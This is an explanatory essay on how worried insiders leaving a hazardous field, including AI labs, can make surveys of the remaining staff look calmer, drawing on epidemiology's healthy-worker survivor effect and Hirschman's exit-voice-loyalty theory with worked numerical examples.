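# When Worried Insiders Leave: Survivorship Bias in a Field's Opinion of Its Own Risks

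## The claim that worried insiders leave and confident ones remain

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members who are still around to observe. It may affect expert opinion about dangerous technology. Journalists, regulators and researchers often ask the people who work on nuclear reactors, pathogens or artificial intelligence (AI) how likely a disaster is. If those who grow most alarmed tend to quit, the people left to answer will sound calmer, on average, than the whole group of people who have done the work. The size of this effect probably differs between fields, and worried people also have reasons to stay.

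An insider is anyone who works or has worked on a hazardous technology, or in an organisation that runs or regulates it. A leaver is an insider who has left the organisation or field in question, and a stayer is one who is still there.

### Why insiders' opinions carry weight

An analyst can work out the rate of house fires or road accidents by counting past ones. But the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so past event data cannot give their probability, as Seth Baum wrote in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says there are no precedents or even close analogies for AI destroying humanity, the event whose probability is known in slang as p(doom).

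Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources on the probability of existential hazards, meaning threats of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They found that 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Every source that discussed AI was in this group.

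Other fields also rely on expert judgment to assess risk. Formal expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists, is an established tool in environmental health, and *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes it as one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned NASA against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses their case to argue that AI differs from older technologies only in degree in this respect, since risk managers routinely have to derive rough probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments.

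Insiders have a particular claim to be among those experts, because they see things that an outside academic may never see, such as internal test results. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how good their protective measures are and how large the various risks may be.

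Roger Cooke's method for combining expert opinions gives more weight to the experts who do best on test questions with known answers. Beard and colleagues judge this method poorly suited to existential risk because nobody can calibrate a person's skill at predicting events without precedent, though they allow that success in forecasting short-term AI milestones might serve as a partial test. The make-up of the panel therefore has a lot of influence over the result. Comparing forecasts with the weather would soon expose an optimistic bias in a team of weather forecasters, but a panel on human extinction gets no such correction, so a bias in its membership can persist for decades.

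### The claim, stated exactly

Suppose that each person who enters a field has a risk estimate, the probability they give to some stated catastrophe, and that people with higher estimates are more likely to leave. This pattern is selective exit. A cohort is everyone who entered the field in a given period, including those who have since left. Under selective exit, the members of a cohort who are still in the field will, on average, report lower risk estimates than the whole cohort would, even if nobody changes their mind or lies.

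The claim is about averages, so it allows for terrified people who stay twenty years and contented ones who leave for better pay. If calm people were more likely to quit, the bias would reverse, and the stayers would report more alarm than the cohort as a whole.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the general mechanism in a 2007 essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. He was trying to explain why some groups become more fanatical after an embarrassment. The usual explanation was that members who cannot admit a mistake talk themselves into stronger belief. Yudkowsky suggested that the doubters may leave first, which would raise the group's average fervour even if no remaining member's beliefs changed. He compared this to the way physicists cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape from a trap, which lowers the average energy of the rest. His evidence was a handful of anecdotes,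 and they concern sceptics leaving believers, the opposite of alarmed engineers leaving confident ones. But he was right to distinguish a change in members' beliefs from a change in who belongs to the group, and the whole subject depends on that distinction.

### A checked example of survivorship bias

Thygesen, Hvidtfeldt and colleagues (2011), in *Quantification of the healthy worker effect*, measured this sort of effect directly, using Danish national registers to study male electricians aged 26 to 56. They picked electricians because the trade has no generally acknowledged occupational disease, so any large difference in death rates would probably come from who was in the trade rather than from the work. Compared with other Danish men of their age, men who were electricians both at the start of the study and two years later died at 0.60 times the rate, and men who were electricians at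 the start but not two years later died at 1.90 times the rate.

Electricians appeared 40% less likely to die because of who gets and keeps the job, not because the work protects them. Sick men stop working, so a study that looks only at electricians on the job will miss them. Healthy men are also more likely to get a job in the first place. When Thygesen and colleagues compared electricians with carpenters and bricklayers, who had been through similar selection on entering and leaving work, the advantage disappeared.

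In a more famous illustration, the statistician Abraham Wald tells the American military during the Second World War to armour bombers where the returning planes had no bullet holes, because planes hit there had not come back. The story makes the idea easy to remember, but it is doubtful as history. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found a solid germ of truth in it but "very little evidence for the best bits".

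The Danish researchers could use a national register, which records a man's death whether or not he still works as an electrician. This gave them a large advantage over anyone studying opinion, since no register records what former reactor operators think about reactors.

### Whose opinion a survey reports

A survey of insiders can be taken to represent current staff, the cohort, or everyone competent to judge the risk. The last group is the widest and includes academics, regulators, retired engineers and people who learned enough about the field to decide against joining it.

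A survey's sampling frame, the list of people from whom it draws respondents, determines which of these groups it can describe. If the frame is a company's staff directory, the answers describe current staff, perhaps very well. Survivorship bias enters when somebody reads those answers as the opinion of the cohort, or of everyone who understands the technology. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* drew a parallel with the philosophy of religion, where most specialists are theists. It would be a mistake to cite that as evidence that most philosophers are theists, because believers are presumably more likely to take up the speciality.

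Even a study designed to avoid selecting for long-serving workers can miss people who leave early. *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* included only workers hired after follow-up began in 1941, so that it would not start with people who had already lasted years in the factories. But it also required three years of employment before a worker could enter the study, and the researchers acknowledge that people who stayed that long may differ from those who left sooner. A survey of experienced AI or nuclear staff with a similar threshold would miss anyone who became worried and left after ten months.

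### Four routes to a confident workforce

If a survey finds that the staff of a hazardous enterprise are confident, selective exit could explain the result. Three other processes could also explain it, even if no worried person quit.

People who tolerate risk well may be drawn to hazardous work, and people who think a technology is monstrous may never apply. In a comment on the LessWrong post *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, an OpenAI employee wrote that many people who take extinction risk seriously refuse to work there. Because these people never joined, tracking down everyone who left would not recover their views. For the same reason, the autoworker study distinguishes a hire effect, which comes from who gets the job, from a survivor effect, which comes from who keeps it. Entry can also have the opposite effect, when people join a field because it worries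 them.

Selective exit, in the strict sense, occurs when worried insiders leave and confident ones stay. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory around the choice between leaving and staying to complain. The same OpenAI employee wrote that people who care a lot about the risk often become very stressed and leave in large part for that reason, and that in most cases the people worried about extinction who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. This is one person's impression of one company. It is also somewhat ambiguous about whether worry itself caused the departures, since a person who left after losing influence might have stayed, just as worried, in a better job.

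Staff may become less worried while they stay. Some will have learned something reassuring about the system, and others will have persuaded themselves that their work is safe because the alternative is unpleasant to live with. Talking with colleagues can also reduce worry. In *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (2019) describes how members of a deliberating group typically end up with a more extreme version of the position they leaned towards at the start. He adds that this shift can grow stronger when members who reject the group's direction leave. A researcher could separate the effect of changed minds from that of departures only by questioning the same people more than once.

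Worried staff may stay and keep their worry to themselves. The signatures on the 2024 open letter fit this possibility. Four of the five signatories then working at an AI company withheld their names, compared with two of the eight former employees. The letter refers to broad confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation. Thirteen people who volunteered to sign a protest letter can't be used to estimate how common silence is, but they do show that leavers can look more alarmed than stayers in the public record partly because they feel freer to speak.

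Departures and silence can shift a group's apparent opinion at the same time. In one of Yudkowsky's anecdotes, a faction on a mailing list insulted the libertarians there until most of them left and most of the others stopped posting. The list moved to the left, and a newcomer reading it afterwards could not have told how much each process had contributed. Someone reading a survey of a confident workforce has much the same trouble telling how far its confidence reflects worried people leaving and how far it reflects worried people keeping quiet.

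The OpenAI employee thought that most staff have no strong beliefs about where their work is heading, just as the average Amazon employee has no strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. If so, some of the apparent confidence in a survey may be indifference.

### When the staff are confident because the risk is low

Sometimes the people who know a system best are calm because they have good reason to be, so the argument above may be wrong to assume that their confidence needs explaining away.

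If a poll of particle collider staff found almost no alarm, the evidence of low risk could plausibly explain the result without any worried staff having left. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began work in the United States in 2000, some members of the public feared that its collisions might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Physicists responded by looking at naturally occurring versions of the same collisions, which had not caused a catastrophe. One team put the chance of disaster over the machine's ten-year life below 2 in 100 million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* disputes that such a bound is reassuring enough by itself, but accepts that it is an upper limit, not an estimate, and that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct.

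Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. The chance of a flaw then matters far more than the calculated risk. The physicists' argument is on paper, so anyone with the training can check it, which is more useful than examining the mood of the workforce. When experts are confident without an argument of that kind, as in much of the opinion that Beard and colleagues reviewed, it matters more who is giving the opinion.

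The risk could also be low even if worried people leave the field in large numbers, because they might be wrong. A survey of those who stayed would then misrepresent what the whole cohort believed but come closer to the truth about the danger. Survivorship bias distorts the measure of a group's opinion, and finding it in a survey does not show that the technology is more dangerous than the stayers think.

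### What has to be true in a given field

The claim holds in a given case only if alarmed insiders are more likely than others to leave, and recent events in AI suggest caution about assuming this. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, key staff who were still there publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists reasons why people who fear the technology keep building it: they think the benefits justify the risk, they think nobody can make the systems safe from a distance, or they expect a less careful rival to get there first. Someone who expects such a rival may feel more obliged to stay as the danger grows.

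Enough people also have to leave to shift the field's average opinion. One resignation from a staff of thousands barely changes that average, even if the resignation gets a lot of attention, and a field with low turnover can keep nearly all of its worried members for years.

Finally, the replacements must be less worried than the people they replace, or the average would return to where it was. In a fast-growing company this condition can matter more than the other two. The OpenAI employee estimated that the company had roughly doubled in size every year. At that pace, at least half the staff have been there for less than a year, and their opinions affect the average more than the departures do. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply internalised what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understood the stakes well, according to Financial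 Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). If he is right, a survey would find different levels of alarm at the two companies, and hiring could explain the difference as easily as departures.

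## How departures change a workforce's average estimate of risk

Departures shift a workforce's average opinion by an amount that depends on how many people have left and how different their views were. A short formula combines these two factors.

### The basic identity

Let q be the share of a cohort that has left. The average risk estimate of the whole cohort is

cohort mean = (1 − q) × stayers' mean + q × leavers' mean

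Someone who takes the stayers' answer for the cohort's therefore makes an error of

stayers' mean − cohort mean = q × (stayers' mean − leavers' mean)

Suppose 1,000 people joined a laboratory and 200 of them later left. The stayers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% on average, and the leavers put it at 30%. The mean for the whole cohort is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%. Even if every stayer answered a survey honestly, the result would be 5%, half the cohort mean. The second formula gives the same gap: 0.2 × (5 − 30) = −5 percentage points.

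The formula multiplies the two factors, so the error is small whenever either is small. If only 20 people had left, with the same views, the stayers' mean would be half a point too low. If 200 had left but averaged 7%, it would be 0.4 points too low. If one person who thinks catastrophe 90% likely resigns from a cohort of 1,000 whose other members average 5%, the mean falls by less than a tenth of a point.

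Survey researchers use the same arithmetic for people who receive a questionnaire and don't answer it. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) notes that this error, nonresponse bias, is a bigger threat when respondents differ more from nonrespondents or when fewer people respond. Its case study, a survey of a product's users, had a response rate of around 0.6%. Both departures and nonresponse can bias a staff survey, since it misses everyone who has left and some of those who remain.

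In practice, the leavers' mean is hard to obtain because employers rarely have a reason to collect it. An analyst who knows only q can still bound the error or reweight the stayers' answers, but must make assumptions about the leavers to do more.

### When everyone has some chance of leaving

The identity describes a cohort after the departures have happened. To see what produces the error, give each person a probability of staying, p, and a risk estimate, y. People with a high p are more likely to be there on the day of the survey, so in a large cohort the stayers' mean will be close to an average weighted by p:

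stayers' mean ≈ average of (p × y) ÷ average of p

The covariance of p and y measures whether they rise and fall together. It equals the average of (p × y) minus the average of p times the average of y. Substituting it into the line above gives

stayers' mean − cohort mean ≈ covariance of p and y ÷ average of p

The covariance is negative when worried people are more likely to leave and positive when calm people are, so its sign gives the direction of the bias.

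Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, give an exact version for a fixed group. It uses the covariance between the quantity being averaged and an indicator that is 1 for people in the data and 0 for people missing from it. In the laboratory, that covariance is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 × 10, or −4 points. Dividing by 0.8, the fraction who stayed, gives −5 points again.

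Heavy turnover produces no bias if it is unrelated to alarm. Suppose the laboratory moves to another city and 800 of its 1,000 people decline to follow, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they think the work is. The expected covariance is zero, so the expected error is zero too. Some error from chance remains. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical chance error is about one point under Kim and Wang's formula for random inclusion. Now suppose only 50 people leave a cohort that averages 10%, and those 50 average 60%. The stayers' mean drops to 7.4%, so a survey can be more misleading after a firm loses 5% of its people than after it loses 80%.

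The average estimate of risk among those who stay can fall even if nobody leaves because of worry. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) describes the case in which the thing a survey measures causes people to drop out, which directly creates a covariance between worry and leaving. A common cause can also create it. Senior engineers may have seen the worst test results and may also get the best outside offers. If they leave for the money, the average among those who stay falls exactly as it would if they had left in protest. A company could truthfully say that nobody had resigned over safety and still have an unrepresentative staff.

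*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) writes the error in a way that separates its ingredients. Applied to a workforce, the formula is

error = correlation × √(number who left ÷ number who stayed) × standard deviation

In the formula, the correlation is between staying and the risk estimate, and the standard deviation is that of the whole cohort's estimates. With a weak correlation of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 20 points, the stayers' mean is one point too low if a fifth of the cohort has left and four points too low if four fifths have left. The error depends on the ratio of leavers to stayers, not on the size of the company, so a survey of 50,000 stayers can be as far off as a survey of 50. Kim and Wang call the correlation term the most critical of the three.

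According to the same paper on vaccine surveys, the correlation can change over time even if people's response habits don't, because the outcome itself is changing. Comparing one year's staff survey with the next therefore may not cancel out the bias. The paper calculates its correlation from the total error, so the figure includes effects of question wording as well as selection. A similar calculation for a workforce would mix the effect of departures with the effect of worried stayers who hide their views.

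### A falling average among people who are all more worried

Suppose a company asks its staff of 100 in two successive years how likely a catastrophe is. In the first year, 60 people say 2%, 30 say 10% and 10 say 40%. Bad test results then raise everyone's estimate by half, to 3%, 15% and 60%. The ten most worried people leave, and so do 15 of the middle group. The company replaces them with 25 recruits who each say 2%.

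| Stage | Staff | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 100 | 8.2% | 2% |
| After every estimate rises by half | 100 | 12.3% | 3% |
| After 25 people leave | 75 | 5.4% | 3% |
| After 25 recruits join | 100 | 4.55% | 3% |

Every one of the original 100 people is more worried than before, but someone who saw only each year's survey mean would report that worry had fallen by almost half. The changes of mind raised the mean by 4.1 points, the departures lowered it by 6.9, and the recruits lowered it by another 0.85.

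In this deliberately extreme example, people leave almost exactly in order of how worried they are. But fewer than 25 departures are enough to hide the rise. If eight of the ten most worried people leave and nobody else does, the mean falls back to just under 8.2%.

In a milder version, 10% of the calm group, 20% of the middle group and 40% of the most worried group leave after the bad results. The 84 people who remain give an average estimate of 10.5%. A survey would correctly show a rise from 8.2%, but would miss a little under half of the full increase. So the average can still move in the right direction even when the most worried staff are four times as likely to leave as the calmest.

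Replacement hiring can add to the effect of departures or undo it. The 25 people who left in the first version averaged 33%, so their replacements would also have to average 33% to keep the mean at 12.3%. Even to return it to the first survey's 8.2%, they would have to average 16.6%, about twice that figure. A company would be unlikely to recruit such worried people by accident, although a laboratory that hires from groups concerned about the technology might come close.

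If the company hires 125 people at 2% instead of 25, its staff grows to 200 and the mean drops to about 3.3%. The median also returns to 2%, because recruits are now a majority. An analyst could remove the recruits' effect by reporting results separately for each year of joining, but each year's group would still be missing the people who had left.

### What the mean and the median each hide

The ten most worried people in the first survey were a tenth of the staff, but their estimates contributed 4 of the 8.2 points in the mean. A few very high estimates can make up much of a mean, which then falls sharply when the people who gave them leave.

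The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. In the example, the middle answer comes from one of the 60 calmest people, and it still would if all 40 of their colleagues left. The median rises from 2% to 3% because those 60 people changed their minds, so in this case it shows the direction of opinion better than the mean does. But it would also be 3% if the leavers had put the risk at 95%, and the first survey's median of 2% doesn't show that one person in ten put the risk at 40%.

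Departures can change the median more than the mean. Suppose 45 people estimate the risk at 2% and 55 at 10%. The median is 10% and the mean is 6.4%. If eleven of the more worried group leave, the median falls to 2%, while the mean falls only to 6.0%. The median changes so much because opinion divides close to the middle, so a few departures change which group is the majority.

A mean of 8.2% could also come from 100 people who all say 8.2%. Departures could not bias that company's average, because everyone there is equally worried. Publishing the full spread of answers would let readers tell these situations apart, but it wouldn't recover the answers of people who had left. In the 100-person example, the share of staff who put the risk at 10% or more falls from 40% to 15% between the two surveys, which is as misleading as the mean.

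### Populations that change differently from their members

Demographers have long dealt with the same problem, because death removes people from a population much as resignation removes them from a staff. In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) analyzed several cases in which the trend for a population differs from the trend for every individual in it.

One of Vaupel and Yashin's examples is the rate of reoffending among released prisoners, which falls as time passes. They show that this rate can fall even if no prisoner becomes less likely to reoffend, because the population could consist of two groups with different, constant rates. In their illustration, four fifths of the population start in a group with a rate of 0.06 per unit of time, and the rest have a rate of 0.01. The observed rate at any moment is the average of the two, weighted by how many people in each group have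 not yet reoffended. It starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by time 75, because the high-rate group shrinks faster.

In another example, closer to the case of opinion, fat fish die at a higher rate than lean ones, and three-year-olds and four-year-olds weigh about the same on average. Each fish may still be gaining weight between those ages, if the deaths of the fattest keep the survivors' average weight from rising. Vaupel and Yashin add that something similar may happen with any characteristic correlated with a person's rate of exit. A worker's estimate of risk is such a characteristic wherever more worried workers leave at a higher rate.

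Growth can make a population's average misleading even without selective exit. Vaupel and Yashin describe how death rates can fall in every part of a population while the overall rate rises, because the part with the higher death rate grows faster. Similarly, a company's average estimate of risk could fall while the estimate in every group rises. Suppose a company has 100 researchers who put the risk at 20% and 100 product staff who put it at 2%, for a mean of 11%. A year later, nobody has left, but the company has hired 300 more product staff. The researchers now say 22% and the product staff say 3%, yet the company's mean has fallen to 6.8%.

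None of this shows that selection explains any particular decline. Some prisoners do reform, and some employees find good reasons to worry less. Vaupel and Yashin say that selection can be unimportant when members of a population are much alike, and that researchers need better ways of telling when it matters. They suggest looking for a mismatch between what is known about individuals and what the population appears to be doing. In a workforce, for example, repeated interviews could show that the same people sound more alarmed each year, while the annual staff survey shows alarm falling.

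### The healthy worker survivor effect

The Danish electricians looked healthy partly because sick men had stopped working. The same process can make a harmful exposure look safer in studies than it is, because the people exposed longest tend to be those who tolerate it best. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker survivor effect.

Fox and Collier (1976), in *Low mortality rates in industrial cohort studies due to selection for work*, studied men in Great Britain who had worked with vinyl chloride, which is used to make PVC plastic. Within five years of entering the industry, the men's death rate was as low as 37% of the rate predicted from national figures. To separate the effect of staying from the effect of being hired, the researchers looked only at men who were alive 15 years after they started. Those who had left the industry had a mortality ratio about 50% higher than those still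 in it. If half of such a group had left, the basic identity implies that the whole group's death rate would be about a quarter higher than the stayers' rate.

Long-serving staff can be less worried than newcomers even if nobody has learned anything or changed their mind, because the most worried people leave fastest. Suppose that each year 10%, 20% and 40% of the original 100 people with risk estimates of 2%, 10% and 40%, respectively, leave. After five years, about 46 people remain, and their average estimate is 4.35%, compared with 8.2% for newcomers with the same mix of estimates as the original 100. It would be a similar mistake to conclude from a survey showing this gap that experience of the technology is reassuring.

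The effect can be large in real data. Keil, Richardson and Troester, in *Healthy Worker Survivor Bias in the Colorado Plateau Uranium Miners Cohort*, examined 4,124 American uranium miners between 1950 and 2005. They expressed the harm from radon, a radioactive gas found in mines, as a time ratio, where 1 means no harm. If exposure at age 20 causes a man to die at 60 instead of 70, he has 40 remaining years instead of 50, so the ratio is 50/40, or 1.25.

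For lung cancer deaths, the ordinary analysis gave a ratio of 1.102 for each 100 units of radon exposure. Correcting for survivor bias raised the ratio to 1.168, so the ordinary analysis had missed 39% of the excess. It had missed 74% of the excess for deaths from all causes.

To make the correction, Keil and colleagues tried different values for radon's effect and, for each one, calculated how long every miner would have lived without the exposure. At the right value, among working miners with similar histories, that lifespan should be unrelated to how much radon a miner received in a given month. Adjusting only for who was still employed would not be enough, because past exposure can affect who stays in the job.

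Their estimate is less precise than it looks. The results were somewhat sensitive to how the researchers modelled exposure. The apparent harm also shrank when they excluded men who had already worked for years before joining the study, which was the opposite of what they expected. Men with above-median exposure were slightly less likely to stop mining than other men, so radon was not simply driving out the men it had harmed most. The link between leaving and dying was much clearer, with a death rate 3.3 times higher while men were away from uranium mining than while they worked in it.

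Survivor bias may also hide a type of harm entirely. Studies of inhaled arsenic had consistently linked it only to lung cancer. Keil and Richardson (2016), in *Reassessing the Link between Airborne Arsenic Exposure among Anaconda Copper Smelter Workers*, reanalysed the records of 8,014 men and found that recent exposure made them more likely to leave work. Using a method designed to account for these departures, they estimated that arsenic caused 22 extra deaths per 1,000 workers by age 70. About 18 of those deaths were from heart disease and other causes besides respiratory cancer, although the estimates for the separate causes had wide margins of error.

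The pattern of leaving can differ even within an occupation. Lee, Jeong and Kim (2025), in *Component Associations of the Healthy Worker Survivor Bias in Medical Radiation Workers*, used records of 93,918 South Korean workers and found that the association between past radiation exposure and employment status ran in opposite directions for men and women. An analyst who applied one group's correction to the other could make the error worse.

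Researchers often leave the effect uncorrected, though they have known about it for decades. *Confounding and the healthy worker survivor effect*, a systematic review of studies of medical radiation workers, found that only 3 studies (18.8%) had tried to correct for it. All 3 adjusted for length of employment in a way that, according to the review, could not fully account for the effect.

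## Exit, voice and loyalty: who leaves first and what the group loses

Departures bias a workforce's opinion only if worry makes people more or less likely to stay, and we cannot work out which by arithmetic. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave a failing organisation, which then loses the critics most likely to make it improve.

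### Exit and voice as responses to decline

When a firm's product gets worse, some customers stop buying it, which Hirschman called exit. Others complain to the manager or organise a protest, which he called voice. He used the same terms for members of a political party and citizens of a state. One person can use both exit and voice, as Hirschman (2008) noted in *Exit and voice*, an entry in a dictionary of economics.

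When customers exit, a firm loses money, but its managers may not be able to tell why they left. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a discussion of Hirschman's theory, makes this point and describes voice, by contrast, as "rich in information". In a laboratory, a resignation letter that cites personal reasons gives managers much less to act on than a memo about a failed test.

Hirschman thought exit worked best when a firm had both alert and inert customers. The alert ones leave early, which warns the managers, while the inert ones keep paying, which gives them time and money to fix the problem. If everyone were alert, the firm might go bankrupt before it could respond.

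Loyalty, in his theory, is an attachment that delays exit and makes voice more likely. A loyal member puts up with decline for longer because she hopes she or someone else can reverse it, and in the meantime she has a reason to speak up. Managers may never hear from a member who leaves at the first disappointment. A loyal member's complaints carry more weight if she could leave, because managers can ignore someone who has no way out.

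Loyalty can also make people slow to notice trouble. Hirschman suggested that someone who endured a lot to join an organisation, such as a harsh initiation, has an interest in believing that it is sound. Once its decline is too obvious to deny, the same person may become one of its most active critics. Long and competitive training might have a similar effect on nuclear engineers, though Hirschman was not writing about them.

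### The Nigerian railways and the public schools

Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways in the 1960s. They were losing freight to lorries, even peanuts hauled from the north to the ports, a distance long enough that rail should have had the advantage. Competition hadn't forced the railways to improve, although standard economics suggested it would.

Hirschman argued that as rail service deteriorated, the shippers who suffered most from delays switched to lorries. The railways lost their business, but the managers felt little pressure because they could count on the national treasury to cover the losses. The shippers who left were also the ones who would have made the most trouble for the managers if they had been stuck with the trains. Without them, nobody complained loudly enough to force a difficult reform. He concluded that the railways might have improved sooner without the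 competition, because angry customers with no alternative would "raise hell".

He then applied the argument to American public schools. Suppose a city's public schools get worse and some parents can afford private ones. Those who care most about education move their children. Losing pupils puts some pressure on the public schools, but they also lose the parents who would have fought hardest for better teaching. The schools may then get worse again, leading the next most concerned parents to leave.

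When a price rises, the first customer to leave is the marginal one, who barely thinks the product worth its price, because a $1,000 increase costs everyone $1,000. Economists usually expect this order of exit, but a decline in quality can reverse it because people value quality differently. Suppose a decline in the public schools is as bad as losing $8,000 a year for one family and $500 a year for another, and a private school costs $5,000 a year. Only the first family has a reason to move, and it may be the one that valued the public school most.

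The prediction reverses when the best school in the city is the one that declines. Parents who care most about education have nowhere better to go, so they stay and complain, while less demanding parents leave for a cheaper school they find good enough. In Hirschman's theory, then, the most concerned people leave first only when they have a better alternative.

Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, tested a related prediction on customers, using tweets sent to major American airlines. People complained more when service got worse, especially where one airline dominated the market. This fits Hirschman's view that people with fewer alternatives use voice. In their model, customers also complain more to a dominant airline because it has more to lose from an unhappy regular customer and is therefore more likely to respond, an incentive the Nigerian managers did not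 have.

### From dissatisfied customers to worried staff

A shipper who switches to lorries no longer suffers from late trains, and a worker who quits a hazardous job escapes the hazard. But an engineer who fears that a reactor will contaminate a city is worried mainly about other people, who are in just as much danger after she resigns. Resigning does free her from taking part in something she thinks is wrong, which may matter a great deal to her.

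What counts as a better alternative also changes. If she thinks her plant is careless and another is careful, she is like the parent with a private school nearby, and the theory predicts that she will move. Her old plant loses a critic, but an industry-wide survey could still include her. If she already works at the plant she considers most careful, she is like the parent at the best school in the city, with nowhere better to go. Hirschman's argument therefore explains who leaves a particular organisation better than it explains who leaves a whole field. It also suggests that worried people may gather in the organisations with the best reputations for safety.

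People who care more about quality don't necessarily have higher risk estimates. One engineer may put the chance of an accident at 1% and find that intolerable, while another puts it at 10% and accepts it for the sake of cheap electricity. If the first resigns and the second stays, the average estimate among the staff goes up, although the plant has lost the person who cared more. Selective exit lowers the stayers' average only if the people who mind the danger most also tend to give the highest estimates. That seems plausible, but Hirschman gave no evidence for it, because he was not writing about estimates of risk.

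Employees usually lose more by leaving than customers do. In a later article, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, that reviewed work on his theory, Hirschman acknowledged that he had treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice except where loyalty was involved, and voice as taking time, effort and sometimes money. Someone who resigns can lose a salary, a pension and, in a specialised field, a career. So a badly worried person with a mortgage may stay while a mildly worried person with savings leaves. He also argued there that voice can become a benefit in itself. People who find campaigning rewarding have a reason to stay in an organisation they think is going wrong.

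The railway case carries over well in one respect. A laboratory with plenty of money can fill a vacancy within months, so a resignation does it little financial harm, just as lost freight did little harm to railway managers who could draw on the treasury. But the laboratory loses whatever that person would have said in later meetings. Its managers may even be relieved. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

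### Leaving a danger that one still has to live with

Hirschman saw that his theory had to treat public goods and what he called public evils differently, because they affect people whether or not they belong to the organisation that produces them. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives in a town where other people's children attend the public ones. If the move makes those schools worse, the family will feel the effects. A parent who foresees this may keep the child in public school, out of public spirit or self-interest.

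When a harm is large enough, exit doesn't let people escape it the way a customer escapes a bad product. A physicist who leaves a weapons programme still lives in a world with nuclear weapons. Hirschman thought such a person was choosing between voice from inside and voice from outside, and had to judge where she would do more good.

Selective exit can run in the opposite direction if worried people see more reason to stay. Suppose everyone at a laboratory thinks that one careful staff member reduces the chance of catastrophe by a hundredth of its value. Someone who puts the risk at 5% expects to lower it by 0.05 percentage points by staying. Someone who puts it at 40% expects to lower it by 0.4 points, so she has eight times as strong a reason to stay. If nothing else differed between them, calm people would be more likely to leave, and the staff would look more worried than the cohort.

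Someone who puts the risk at 40% probably also feels worse about contributing to the project, and she may doubt that anyone listens to her. Whether worried people leave depends on how much influence they think they have. A laboratory that ignores its critics gives them less reason to stay, so it may end up with a less worried staff than an equally dangerous laboratory that listens.

Hirschman argued that if an organisation becomes more harmful as it declines, its critics may find it harder to leave the longer they wait, because they grow more convinced they must stay to prevent something worse. He thought this reasoning was usually an excuse for opportunism. But he conceded that when governments can do enormous damage, it may help to have some officials with enough "spinelessness" to keep their jobs, provided they speak up at the decisive moment.

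### Officials who did not resign over Vietnam

Insiders who wait for the decisive moment to resign may never feel that it has arrived. Hirschman was struck that no senior official who opposed the Vietnam War had resigned from President Lyndon Johnson's administration in public protest. He found this odd in the United States, where people had so often solved their problems by moving somewhere else.

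Hirschman drew on *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), in which James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who had worked in the government, described how the administration domesticated its doubters. When George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to question the war, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. This let Ball feel that he had done his duty and let the others feel that they had heard both sides. President Johnson was said to greet another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" when he arrived at meetings.

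Hirschman argued that the dissenters lost their power under this arrangement. Once everyone knew what Ball would say, they could discount it in advance. Because the dissenters kept hoping for a little influence over a very important decision, they overestimated what they were achieving. He thought a public resignation by a respected insider would often have had more effect.

In this case, the lack of departures misled the public more than the actual departures did. An anonymous poll of senior officials in 1965 would have counted Ball among the doubters, because he was still in government. But the public did not know the extent of his doubts, and he left quietly in 1966.

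### How rarely officials resign in protest

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck counted resignations among American and British officials who left office in the twentieth century. They classed a resignation as a protest if the official publicly criticised the government between six months before leaving and two years after, and if the criticism was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable". Shapiro's critical assessment, *Book Review* (1976), gives the main figures.

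| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later did so | 20% | 41.7% |

Weisband and Franck attributed the American figures to an ethic of team play that punishes people who break ranks. Only 11.8% of Americans who resigned in protest returned to government in any capacity, compared with 35.8% of those who left quietly. A British minister who resigns normally keeps a seat in Parliament, which gives them a place to speak and a route back to office that an American cabinet member lacks.

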